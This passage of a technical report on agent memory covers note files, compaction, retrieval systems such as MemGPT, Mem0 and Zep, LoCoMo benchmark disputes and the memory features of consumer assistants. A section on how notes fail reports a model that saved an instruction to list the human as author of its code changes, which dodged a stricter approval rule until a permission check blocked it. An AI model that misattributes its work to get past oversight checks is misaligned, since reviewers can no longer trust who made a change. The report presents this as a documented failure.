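|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Views the directory | 1,952 | Views the directory | 1,952 |
| 2 | Opens the notes | 2,043 | Searches | 2,056 |
| 3 | Reads the four new documents | 5,737 | Searches | 2,415 |
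| 4 | Updates the notes | 170,401 | Searches | 2,755 |
| 5 | Records a brief finding | 172,415 | Reads four documents | 3,277 |
| 6 | Answers | 172,623 | Reads the other four | 168,250 |
| 7 | | | Creates a file of notes | 332,824 |
| 8 | | | Records a brief finding | 333,872 |
| 9 | | | Answers | 333,977 |

The notes saved the agent from rereading four documents and roughly halved the final context. Across all calls, the model processed about 525,000 input tokens with the notes and 1.18 million without them. The first session had used another 524,000, but the two sessions with memory together still processed fewer tokens than the single session without notes, because neither held all eight documents at once.

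For half of its comparison, though, the agent relied on notes that were less than 2% as long as the documents they were based on. It did not reopen any of those documents, so it couldn't use details that the first session had left out of the notes. He compared the number of file reads and the size of the context, but not the quality of the two final texts. The prompts also told the agent to save its findings and use them later, so the runs do not show whether it would have done so unprompted.

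The agent with the empty directory still finished the task because it could still read the documents. The experiment therefore shows that notes can save work, but it doesn't show that they let an agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. He also points out that with sparse notes, the agent would have had to go back to the documents.

Her run with clearing, compaction and memory all turned on shows why the timing of the model's notes matters. The agent saved notes on the first four documents while their text was still in the context window. It then read the other four, but compaction replaced everything with a 2,839-token summary before the agent had saved notes on them. It reopened its first file and wrote the second from the summary, without rereading the documents. The files are similar in length (about 2,610 and 2,254 tokens), but the second can contain little from the documents that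 the summary left out. A later session could not tell this from the file's name or length.

### Anthropic's early results

*Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, the September 2025 post in which Anthropic introduced the memory tool, reports an internal test of agentic search, in which an agent looks for information over many steps. The memory tool and tool-result clearing (which Anthropic calls context editing) together improved performance by 39% over the baseline, while clearing alone improved it by 29%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84%.

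The 84% figure came from clearing alone, without memory files. Clearing also produced most of the improvement in the first test. If both percentages in that test are relative to the same baseline, a score of 50 would have risen to 64.5 with clearing and to 69.5 with both methods. The memory tool would then have added about 8% to the score reached with clearing alone.

These results show little about work across sessions. In a long search, the memory tool can help within a single session by saving findings before clearing removes them. In the 100-turn test, agents without clearing failed because they ran out of context, so another way of freeing space might have worked just as well. Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores or the number of tasks, and the results date from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several model generations ago.

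### Do newer models gain more from memory?

To answer this, a developer would have to run an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each with and without memory files. Anthropic reported one such comparison, on the card game Slay the Spire, in its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5. The company said that persistent memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often.

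Anthropic gives no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. If both models had scored 10 without memory, Opus 4.8 could have risen to 11 and Fable 5 to 13, or they could have risen to 20 and 40. The figure for the final act may largely reflect Fable 5's greater general ability. The notes that help in a game also differ from those a project needs. General lessons, such as which cards work well together, help a player in many games, whereas the web shop's agent needs particular facts that it may have seen only once.

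Other releases from 2026 add little. Anthropic published one *System Card* (2026), a detailed report on tests before release, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and another for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Neither lists an evaluation that compares results with and without memory. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer whose monitoring agent had flagged a possible fault. The agent checked its assumption against the live system, found that the signal was harmless, corrected its memory and stopped the monitoring queries it no longer needed. Developers would want this behaviour, but this is a single favourable account.

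The harness may matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, a project by Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, in which agents won the game's sequel after leading models had repeatedly failed at it. The system rebuilds the agent's context for every decision from a fixed set of organized information, and the agent never sees its chat log. Newer models may well gain more from memory files, but the only figure that supports this comes from one game, and organizing the memory differently could change the gap between the models.

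### How a model's own notes fail

Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and describes several mistakes in detail in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two of the mistakes involved memory files.

In one case, the memory worked as intended but carried a way around a safety rule from one session to another. Code changes written by an agent needed two approvals, while those written by a person needed only one. Claude had saved a harmful instruction to always name the human user as the author. When a user later asked it to help merge some code, Claude followed the note and prepared a change in the user's name, but a permission check blocked it.

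In the other case, the model had a good note but looked at it too late. A user had asked for improvements to a website, and Claude built its own tool for taking screenshots. The tool risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. Claude noticed this but did not treat it as a reason to stop. Its project memory already described the user's preferred method, which had worked for the same project on the same computer. Claude recalled this method about 30 turns after noticing the meeting, and it then worked in a single run.

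Anthropic also lists two broader patterns. The model sometimes repeated a mistake even though a memory file contained the correction, and it sometimes took a consequential action based on a note it hadn't verified. The card doesn't count memory failures separately, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Clutter is a problem even if every note was correct when the model wrote it. One file might list the web shop's discount codes as unfinished and another as complete. The standard directory listing shows no dates, so the agent would have to use the files' contents or the code to work out which file is newer. The tool's description includes an instruction to keep the directory organized, and Anthropic offers developers an extra prompt to use if Claude still lets it get cluttered.

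How well a memory tool works therefore depends on the model's judgment. The model has to identify what a later session will need, keep the files orderly enough to find the current version, and open the right file before it acts. Three extensions do some of this work for the model or make its mistakes easier to repair.

### A log that the agent can query

Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a complete log outside the context window, including information the model never wrote down. The harness adds each event to the log as it happens and never changes earlier ones. If the harness crashes, a new one can load the log and continue from the last event.

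Anthropic describes a function called getEvents() that returns any stretch of the log by position. The agent can continue from where it last stopped reading, go back to a few events before a certain moment, or reread what led up to an action. The harness can shorten or rearrange these events before they enter the context window. If the web shop's memory file records only that the bulk import failed, the agent could reread the events from that attempt and find that the dates were corrupted.

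Selecting events by position works well when the agent knows roughly where to look, but less well when it needs to find a remark the user made sometime in the past month. As with a saved transcript, an agent that has forgotten a prohibition may also have no reason to look for it. Anthropic has described the design but has not reported whether agents complete more work with it.

### "Dreaming"

In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a research preview of a process called dreaming. It runs on a schedule, reviewing past sessions and stored memories for patterns and then rewriting the memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first.

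Because dreaming covers many sessions, it can find things that a single agent would miss, such as a mistake that several agents repeat or a preference that a team shares. Suppose three agents working on the web shop each exceed the payment service's limit of ten requests a minute, but only one records the limit. Dreaming could add it to the memory that all three use. It can also merge overlapping files, which leaves the working model with less tidying to do.

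The one customer result for dreaming comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Its agents remembered workarounds for certain file types and tools, and their completion rate rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. Anthropic gives neither the original rate nor the number of tasks, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have completed fewer than about 17% of the tasks at first. If a single file type caused many of the failures, one note about how to open it could explain much of the increase. The result is therefore a poor guide to what dreaming would do for an agent that already succeeds most of the time. It is also unclear whether the agents used for comparison had ordinary memory without dreaming or no memory at all.

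Rewriting the memory carries some of the same risks as summarizing a conversation. A process that looks for recurring patterns is likely to keep a lesson that appears in ten sessions, but it may discard a prohibition that the user stated once. A developer reviewing the changes can catch this only by noticing that the prohibition is missing.

### A second agent that reminds the first

An agent can also fail to use information that is still available, or even still in its context window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, tried to prevent this with a separate memory agent that watches the working agent and decides when to interrupt it. At each memory step, it does the following:

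1. It reads the task, the last eight messages and its own store of notes.
2. It updates the notes, which cover stable facts and requirements, earlier attempts and their results, and a private account of progress that the working agent never sees.
3. It writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call, or stays silent.

In one test, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without the memory agent, but when the memory agent was present, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified record.

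Wu and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solve technical tasks on a command line, and 85 of its 89 tasks produced valid results both with and without the memory agent. In tau2-Bench, agents handle 278 simulated customer conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent throughout:

| Benchmark | Working model | Without memory agent | With memory agent | Additional tasks solved |
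|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| tau2-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| tau2-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

The weaker model gained more on both benchmarks. Chance could easily explain the small gains for Opus 4.6. Each task is also a single stretch of work, so the results measure whether an agent uses what it learned during a task, not whether it carries that knowledge into another session.

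Sonnet 4.5's gains are hard to attribute to memory, because it was receiving advice from a stronger model. Wu and colleagues compared several versions of the system on tau2-Bench, with Sonnet 4.5 as the working model:

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Full system | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| All notes shown at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
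| A reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Advice without stored notes | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Wu and colleagues prefer the full system because it has the highest average when the three areas count equally. But over all tasks, Opus 4.6 helped almost as much when it had no stored notes and could only comment on recent messages, and constant reminders did about as well as selective ones. The full system led constant reminders by six points on the airline tasks, a difference of only three tasks out of 50. Showing the working agent all the notes helped least overall, which fits the idea that someone has to pick out what matters now, although the differences are small.

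Each memory step requires an extra call to a frontier model, and in these tests the memory agent ran at every step of the task. On tau2-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 with reminders from Opus 4.6 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 alone (61.8% against 66.2%). A developer who can afford to run the stronger model at every step may get better results by having it do the task itself. On Terminal-Bench, however, the combination solved two more tasks than Opus 4.6 alone.

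A smaller memory agent would be cheaper, but it needs training for the job. Without that training, the open model Qwen3.5-27B lowered a larger Qwen model's average score on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training on examples and then with reinforcement learning, it raised the score to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, the trained version raised the larger model's success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks solved.

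Even Opus 4.6 misjudged when to interrupt. It sometimes stated a guess too confidently, repeated information the working agent already had, or raised an unnecessary concern that led to extra checks.

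## Retrieval memory: extracting, storing and searching past information

With a memory tool, the model has to guess from file names which notes to open. Retrieval memory instead searches many small entries. In most of these systems, a program also selects what to store, so the working model doesn't have to stop to write notes.

### From a remark to a line in the context window

Suppose the web shop's owner mentions in session 9 that the payment service has raised its limit from ten requests a minute to 30. A typical system handles the remark like this:

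1. A language model reads the message along with some earlier conversation and extracts a statement that makes sense on its own, such as "The payment service allows 30 requests a minute."
2. The system stores the statement with a date and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Statements with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. It looks for older entries on the same subject. It may replace the entry about the ten-request limit, mark it as outdated or leave both in place.
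4. In a later session, a query starts the search. Some systems use the user's latest message, while others let the agent write its own query, such as "payment rate limit".
5. The system scores the entries against the query and selects a fixed number of the best.
6. It inserts these entries into the prompt as ordinary text.

The rule about the customer table could get lost in step 1, or in step 5 if the agent searches for "duplicate accounts" and the rule ranks too low.

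### Ranking by similarity and age

The usual measure of how well an entry matches a query is the cosine similarity of their embeddings q and v:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Real embeddings are long (1,024 numbers in one system described below), but two numbers are enough for an example. Let the query "How many requests a minute can we send to the payment service?" have the embedding (4, 3), and let the store contain both limits:

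| Entry | Embedding | Cosine | Age | Recency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten requests a minute | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 60 days | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30 requests a minute | (5, 12) | 0.86 | 3 days | 0.93 | 0.88 |

By similarity alone, the outdated limit wins, because its wording happens to be closer to the question. Cosine similarity measures what a statement is about and not whether it is still true. The last column uses a rule that also weighs age:

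score = 0.7 × cosine + 0.3 × 2^(−age in days / 30).

The recency term halves every 30 days, which is enough to rank the new limit first. *Time and Space* (2026) describes a 2023 design that also ranks memories by recency and relevance, and adds importance as a third factor.

The same scoring rule can rank old but still valid information too low. For a query about removing duplicate customer accounts, suppose the 60-day-old instruction to leave the customer table alone has a cosine similarity of 0.92, and a three-day-old note about duplicate products scores 0.80. The combined scores are 0.72 for the instruction and 0.84 for the note. If the store held a few dozen recent notes like that one, the instruction would not reach the context window. *Time and Space* notes that a timestamp shows when the system recorded a memory but not how long the fact holds.

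Embeddings handle exact names and numbers poorly, so many systems add a keyword search. The standard method, BM25, scores an entry by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It reliably finds entries containing "order 1042" but may miss a paraphrase that an embedding would catch.

### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the window

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its large disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model edits through function calls, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the window, a database called recall storage keeps every message, and another called archival storage holds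 other information the model saves.

When the window fills up, the system proceeds in three steps:

1. At about 70% of the window, it warns the model that it will soon remove messages, so the model can save what matters.
2. When the window is full, it removes messages amounting to about half the window and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.
3. The removed messages remain in recall storage, where the model can search them and page through the results.

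This method adds an advance warning and a searchable archive to compaction. As with a transcript saved to disk, the model's context may not show that there is anything to search for. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem "memory blindness".

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier chat sessions of roughly a dozen messages each. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% correctly from a summary of the sessions and 93.4% with MemGPT. But *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 94.4% when given the whole conversation and 78.6% when given the paper's own session summaries. The test therefore shows that searching the original messages beats a poor summary, but it can't show an advantage over giving the model every message, because all 60 or so fit easily in its context window.

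### Mem0: add, update, delete or leave alone

The company Mem0 concentrates on keeping the store small and current. Its system, as Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe it, runs after every exchange. A model (GPT-4o mini in their tests) receives the newest pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and it extracts facts worth keeping from the new pair. For each fact, a search finds the ten most similar entries in the store. The model then compares the fact with those entries and chooses one of four operations:

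| Operation | When the model chooses it | Example from the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | No equivalent entry exists | "Customers can't combine discount codes" is new |
| UPDATE | The fact adds detail to an entry | The ten-request limit applies to each account separately |
| DELETE | The fact contradicts an entry | The limit is now 30, so the entry with ten goes |
| NOOP | The store needs no change | The owner repeats that discount codes can't be combined |

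The test conversations averaged 26,000 tokens, according to Chhikara and colleagues, and the store came to about 7,000. But a wrong deletion can't be undone. If the owner allows the agent to correct one misspelled name in the customer table, the model could treat this as contradicting the general prohibition and delete the prohibition. Mem0 has since changed the design to preserve history, and its search now matches on meaning, keywords and the names of people and things.

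According to Zep, a competitor of Mem0, Mem0's default extractor discards the assistant's messages. This may do little harm in a chat about the user's life, but in a coding project the extractor could miss what the agent discovers, such as that a bulk import corrupts dates.

### Graph memories: relations with dates

Zep, also a company, stores memories as a graph built by its engine Graphiti. The graph has three layers. The bottom layer keeps the raw messages. Above it are entities, such as people, products or services, with facts as links between them, and the top layer contains summaries of closely connected groups. If the owner says on 2 May that the payment limit rose on 20 April, the old fact would look roughly like this:

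```text
(web shop) --RATE_LIMITED_BY--> (payment service)
Fact: The shop may send ten requests a minute.
True in the world:  6 March to 20 April
Held as current:    6 March to 2 May
```

The four dates are the main difference from Mem0's original design. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts in the graph. If the new fact contradicts an old one for the same period, Graphiti records that the old one stopped being true on the date the new one became true. It deletes nothing, so an agent can find out both what the limit is now and why the code from early April sends so few requests. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of asking where a user lived in February after the user has moved.

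Graphiti searches by embedding, by keyword and by following links from the entities it has found. It then reorders the results and inserts the best facts into the prompt with their date ranges, along with short descriptions of the entities.

All this depends on how well the language model extracts entities and facts. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 difficult cases about updating and forgetting. Graphiti did best on facts with a time limit, which its dates are meant to handle, but it passed only 24% of those cases. Systems that kept the raw text passed 82 to 100% in most categories. Graphiti's search returned rewritten facts without the exact wording that many of the cases depended on, so the gap reflects lost wording more than wrong dates.

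Mem0 tested a graph version of its system, and the benefit was small. The graph version scored 68.4% overall, against 66.9% for plain statements. It did better on questions about time (58.1% against 55.5%) but worse on questions that combine facts from several sessions (47.2% against 51.2%), where one would expect links between facts to help. It also doubled the size of the store. Chhikara and colleagues report that Zep's graph took up more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, over twenty times the length of the conversation, because it stored a summary at every entity.

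### Keeping the raw history instead

Alternatively, the system can skip extraction, cut the transcript into pieces, store each with its embedding and search them by meaning, by keyword or both. Storing the history this way takes little compute, whereas extraction needs a language model to process every exchange. *Agent Memory* (2026) finds that systems which reduce history to single facts need far less compute for each query but orders of magnitude more model input to build the store.

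In Mem0's tests, searching raw pieces of the conversation scored 61.0% at best, lower than using extracted facts. The comparison put raw text at some disadvantage, though, because the search returned at most two pieces. The best setting used 256-token pieces, so the model answered from about 512 tokens, compared with 1,764 from Mem0's own system. Chhikara and colleagues ruled out more than two pieces because they would cover the whole conversation, but this is true only of the largest pieces they tried.

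*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the options more systematically. Storing single rounds, meaning one user message and its reply, worked better than storing whole sessions. Reducing the rounds to facts about the user lowered accuracy overall because details disappeared, although it helped with questions that span several sessions. The best arrangement kept the original round as the text to return and added the extracted facts to the index, which raised accuracy by 5.4%. Retrieval on questions about time improved by 6.8 to 11.3% when a strong model worked out the relevant dates from the question and narrowed the search to them.

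Searching raw history works worst when facts change. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested simple versions of each design with GPT-4.1 mini on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. When the user had revised a fact, the agent completed an average of 50% of tasks with an embedding search and 90% with a fact store that overwrites old values. The search returned both the old and new values without showing which was newer. On IT tasks that needed several unchanged facts, the agent completed 95% with the search but only 40% with the fact store, because the model that extracted facts for the store had missed many of them. The figures for each field come from about 20 tasks each, and the search results for revised facts varied widely between models.

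### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval ask

Most published scores for retrieval memory come from two benchmarks. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced one of them, LoCoMo, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They gave two language-model agents personalities and timelines of life events, let them chat over many sessions, and had people correct the conversations. The version in common use has ten conversations with an average of 27 sessions each. *AMA* (2026) puts the average conversation at 16,600 tokens, well below Mem0's figure.

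A typical question is "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" Of the 1,540 questions that most reported results cover, 841 need a single fact, 282 combine several, 321 are about time and 96 also require general knowledge. Vendors usually leave out a fifth group, questions about things that were never mentioned, because it lacks reference answers.

LoCoMo originally graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer:

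F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Chhikara and colleagues point out the flaw with the answer "Alice is born in July" where the reference is "Alice was born in March". Three of five words match, so a wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.6. Vendors now mostly use a language model as judge, which compares the two for meaning.

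LongMemEval has 500 human-written questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Each question has its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the longer version. The facts needed to answer the questions come up in passing in these chats. For example, a user asking about audiobooks mentions a 45-minute commute, and much later asks how long the commute is. Other questions require the system to count the instruments a user has mentioned in different sessions, recognize that a trip to Paris came after one to Hawaii, or say that the user never mentioned a 30-gallon fish tank. Rasmussen and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-4o, using a separate prompt for each type of question.

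On the shorter version, they found that Zep raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.2% with the full history in the context window to 71.2%, using 1,600 tokens instead of 115,000. But accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell from 94.6% to 80.4%. The comparison used models from 2024, which lost track of long texts much more easily than current ones, so Zep's advantage may have shrunk.

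### The dispute over LoCoMo scores

The Mem0 paper of April 2025 ranked Mem0 above all the other memory systems it tested, including Zep. Zep replied with a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, which says Mem0 made three mistakes when running Zep: it registered both speakers as the same user, wrote dates into the messages instead of the field meant for them, and ran searches one after another instead of in parallel. After correcting these mistakes, Zep measured its own score at 75.1%, compared with the 66.0% Mem0 had reported. The first version of the post gave a higher figure, which Zep withdrew as a miscalculation.

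According to Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a comparison by a rival project, Mem0 published a rebuttal that accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0's system in turn. Both accusations are plausible, because each side knows best how to set up its own product and has no incentive to tune the other's. Zep's most damaging observation was that, in Mem0's own results, a model that read the whole conversation scored 72.9%, higher than any of the memory systems. Mem0 mainly argued that its product was faster. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds with the full conversation and at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0.

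### Plain file search as a baseline

The team behind MemGPT, now at the company Letta, entered the dispute in August 2025. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) describes an agent that had no special memory system. Letta put each LoCoMo conversation into a file and gave GPT-4o mini a tool to search it by meaning, another to search for exact text and a third to submit its answer. The agent could rephrase its query and search again as often as it liked. It scored 74.0%:

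| Method | LoCoMo score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces, one search | 61.0% | Mem0 |
| Zep | 66.0% | Mem0 |
| Mem0 | 66.9% | Mem0 |
| Mem0 with graph | 68.4% | Mem0 |
| Whole conversation in the window | 72.9% | Mem0 |
| File search by the agent | 74.0% | Letta |
| Zep | 75.1% | Zep |

The difference between the 61.0% and the 74.0% probably comes from the repeated searches, since both methods used the original text. An agent that can turn the question about Calvin into "Calvin motivation setbacks", read the results and try again depends much less on how the first search ranks the results. Letta's explanation is that models practise file operations heavily in training for coding, so they use them better than unfamiliar memory tools. Letta sells an agent platform, so it had reasons to favour this conclusion. It complained that Mem0 never explained how it had run MemGPT on LoCoMo, although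 Mem0's paper lists MemGPT among methods with published results and marks only one of those as a rerun.

Mem0 counters that file memory works only while it is small, rarely changes and has a single writer. The objection is fair for loading a whole file into every prompt, but weaker for searching one. Organizing the files can reduce how much an agent reads during a search. *Librarian Agents* (2026) took 49 collections of notes that a model had sorted into folders and removed the folder structure. Accuracy on 435 questions stayed about the same (55.9% with folders, 57.7% without), but without folders the agent read about 50% more tokens to navigate the notes.

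A search that returns a fixed number of entries can't answer some questions. If the web shop's agent has moved 60 product pages and the search returns 20 entries, the agent can't tell from them how many pages it has moved. It needs an up-to-date list. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) tested tasks such as counting, tracking changing states and maintaining a tree of relations, and found that pure retrieval stopped working beyond a certain problem size.

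### Scores in 2026

LoCoMo scores have since risen by more than 20 points. The figures below come from the vendors, partly from a list that Mem0 maintains:

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroMemory | 96.1% | Not listed |
| Zep | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Mem0 | 91.6% or 92.5% | 93.4% |
| ByteRover | 92.2% | Not listed |
| Dakera | 88.2% | Not listed |

Zep and Mem0 each lead the other on one of the two benchmarks. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports that its LoCoMo comparison used the same prompts and judge for both products. Hebb Mind, however, could not reproduce Mem0's 91.6% score with Mem0's public test program.

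Better memory is only one possible reason for the rise. AutoMem, another vendor, cites a system whose score rose from 84.2% to 94.9% when its developers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini as the answering model and left the memory unchanged. The systems also return more text than they used to. On LoCoMo, Zep now supplies 5,760 tokens per question and Mem0 6,956, which is more than a third of an average conversation by *AMA*'s count.

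LoCoMo may no longer separate the leading systems. AutoMem reports that an audit by Penfield Labs found errors in 6.4% of the benchmark's reference answers, and that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. If the errors are spread evenly over the questions, a system that answered everything correctly would score 93.6% with a strict judge. A higher score would mean the system matched some of the wrong references or the judge was lenient. BEAM, a newer benchmark with histories of up to ten million tokens, leaves more room for improvement. Mem0 reports 64.1% on it at one million tokens and 48.6% at ten million.

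### Why recall is not the same as action

Benchmark questions make it clear that the past matters and usually name what to look up, but requests in a project rarely do either. A request to remove duplicate accounts, for example, doesn't mention the rule about the customer table. Even if a search returns the rule, the agent still has to let it override the request, and benchmarks don't test that step because they end once the model has stated the fact.

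Real tasks also tend to need several facts at once, so occasional misses add up, as failures do over many sessions. Unlike a wrong answer on LoCoMo, which doesn't affect the next question, a wrong change to a database is still there in the next session.

The benchmark histories are about hobbies, trips and preferences, while an agent's history consists mostly of tool outputs, failed attempts and intermediate conclusions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemGym* that this difference is why memory systems developed on chat benchmarks transfer poorly to coding and web navigation. A study by He and colleagues likewise reports that agents with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores do poorly when later sessions depend on earlier ones.

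## Memory features in assistants and coding products

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly store information about people, and LoCoMo and LongMemEval test this kind of memory too. Coding products and agents that work for a whole team store more about the work. For example, the web shop owner's preference for short reports applies to every project and rarely changes, while the list of pages the agent has already moved to the new database matters in only one project and may change every hour.

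### What the assistants remember

The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* and Google's help pages. Some features depend on the plan and region.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it uses | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, connected apps such as Gmail | Topics saved during chats; on paid plans, also a search of past chats | Past chats, saved instructions, connected Google apps such as Gmail and Photos |
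| Who decides what to save | Mostly the model, but the user can ask it to remember something | Mostly the model, but the user can ask | Mostly the model, but the user can ask |
| How it reaches a new chat | ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer | Saved topics are available from the next chat on; searches appear as tool calls | Gemini uses its profile of the user and the connected apps |
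| Scope | The user's account or a single project | The user's account, plus a separate memory for each project | The user's account |
| How to inspect it | An editable summary, and a list of sources under some answers | A list of all topics, which the user can open and edit | An editable summary with a history of changes |

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently moved in opposite directions. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the model usually wrote only after a strong cue such as "remember". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats, and in June 2026 it made an improved version the basis of the whole system. The process can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there. OpenAI calls this dreaming, which is also Anthropic's name for its scheduled rewriting of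 agents' memories.

Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats, updated every 24 hours. For most users, Anthropic has replaced it with short files on separate topics, which Claude updates during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a file that contains a company's old name, which the user can correct once for all later conversations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, shares this memory when it runs in the cloud. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion.

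Separate entries are better than a summary for instructions that must keep their exact wording. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user had treated the old list of memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the switch to a summary disruptive. This is a single complaint, but the compaction experiments showed that rewritten summaries easily lose instructions. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

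Google began rolling out Gemini's editable summary in November. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) writes that the summary sorts details into categories such as background, relationships, work and interests. Google officially limits it to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge could open it with a free account outside the country.

Deleting a remembered fact can take several steps because the products keep copies. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it, such as a file. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, the user must delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Even then, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to keep chats for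 up to three years if human reviewers have seen them.

### When personal memory makes an answer worse

OpenAI evaluated its new memory system in three ways. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| What OpenAI tested | Example | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Recommending equipment that fits the user's camera | 67.9% | 82.8% |
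| Following preferences | Suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | Finding a restaurant near home after a trip | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These internal tests compare two versions of memory, so they don't show how much better either version is than no memory. If the 2026 test also used a newer model, some of the improvement may come from the model.

The third test covers cases in which memory can do harm. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back in California asks for takeaway food and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. An assistant without memory would have had no reason to choose Singapore. On this test, the new system still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong.

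A stored preference can also be correct but irrelevant to the request, as when a vegetarian asks for a menu for guests who eat meat. OpenAI's description of the preference test covers only cases where the preference should affect the answer. A system that applied every stored preference to every request could do very well on such a test and still give those guests a vegetarian menu.

It can be hard to tell whether a remembered preference should affect an answer. OpenAI shows two itineraries for a trip to Singapore, one written with memory and one without. The version with memory ranks the city's food markets last because the user dislikes cramped seating. The user may want this ranking, or may have mentioned the seating only because of one bad dinner.

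All three assistants let users limit the effect of memory. ChatGPT users can mark a source as irrelevant, Gemini users can press a button to regenerate an answer without personalization, and Claude users can turn memory off for a chat before sending the first message. The first two controls help only if the user suspects that memory affected the answer. ChatGPT's list of sources can help users notice this, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the response.

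### Keeping one project's memory separate

Keeping each project's memory separate prevents some of these mistakes. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on them. Claude gives each project its own memory but normally combines it with the user's general memory, and what it learns in the project can also appear in chats elsewhere. The user can turn off this connection on the project's page.

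This keeps the web shop's request limit out of a conversation about another shop. But neither company describes its project memory as a complete record of finished and unfinished work. Anthropic lists "project details and ongoing work" among the things Claude remembers, and Claude chooses which details to save. An agent moving hundreds of product pages would still need a progress file to track which ones remain.

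### Claude Code's automatic notes

Claude Code writes notes for itself as it works, in addition to reading the CLAUDE.md file that people maintain. This feature, called auto memory, is on by default. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes four kinds of notes, shown here with invented examples from the web shop:

| Kind | What Claude Code saves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user's role, expertise and working preferences | The owner doesn't write code |
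| Feedback | Corrections, and approaches the user has confirmed | Show the owner each page before starting the next |
| Project | Ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and git history don't show | The migration must be finished before the December sale |
| Reference | Where to find information outside the project | Customers' complaints are in the support system |

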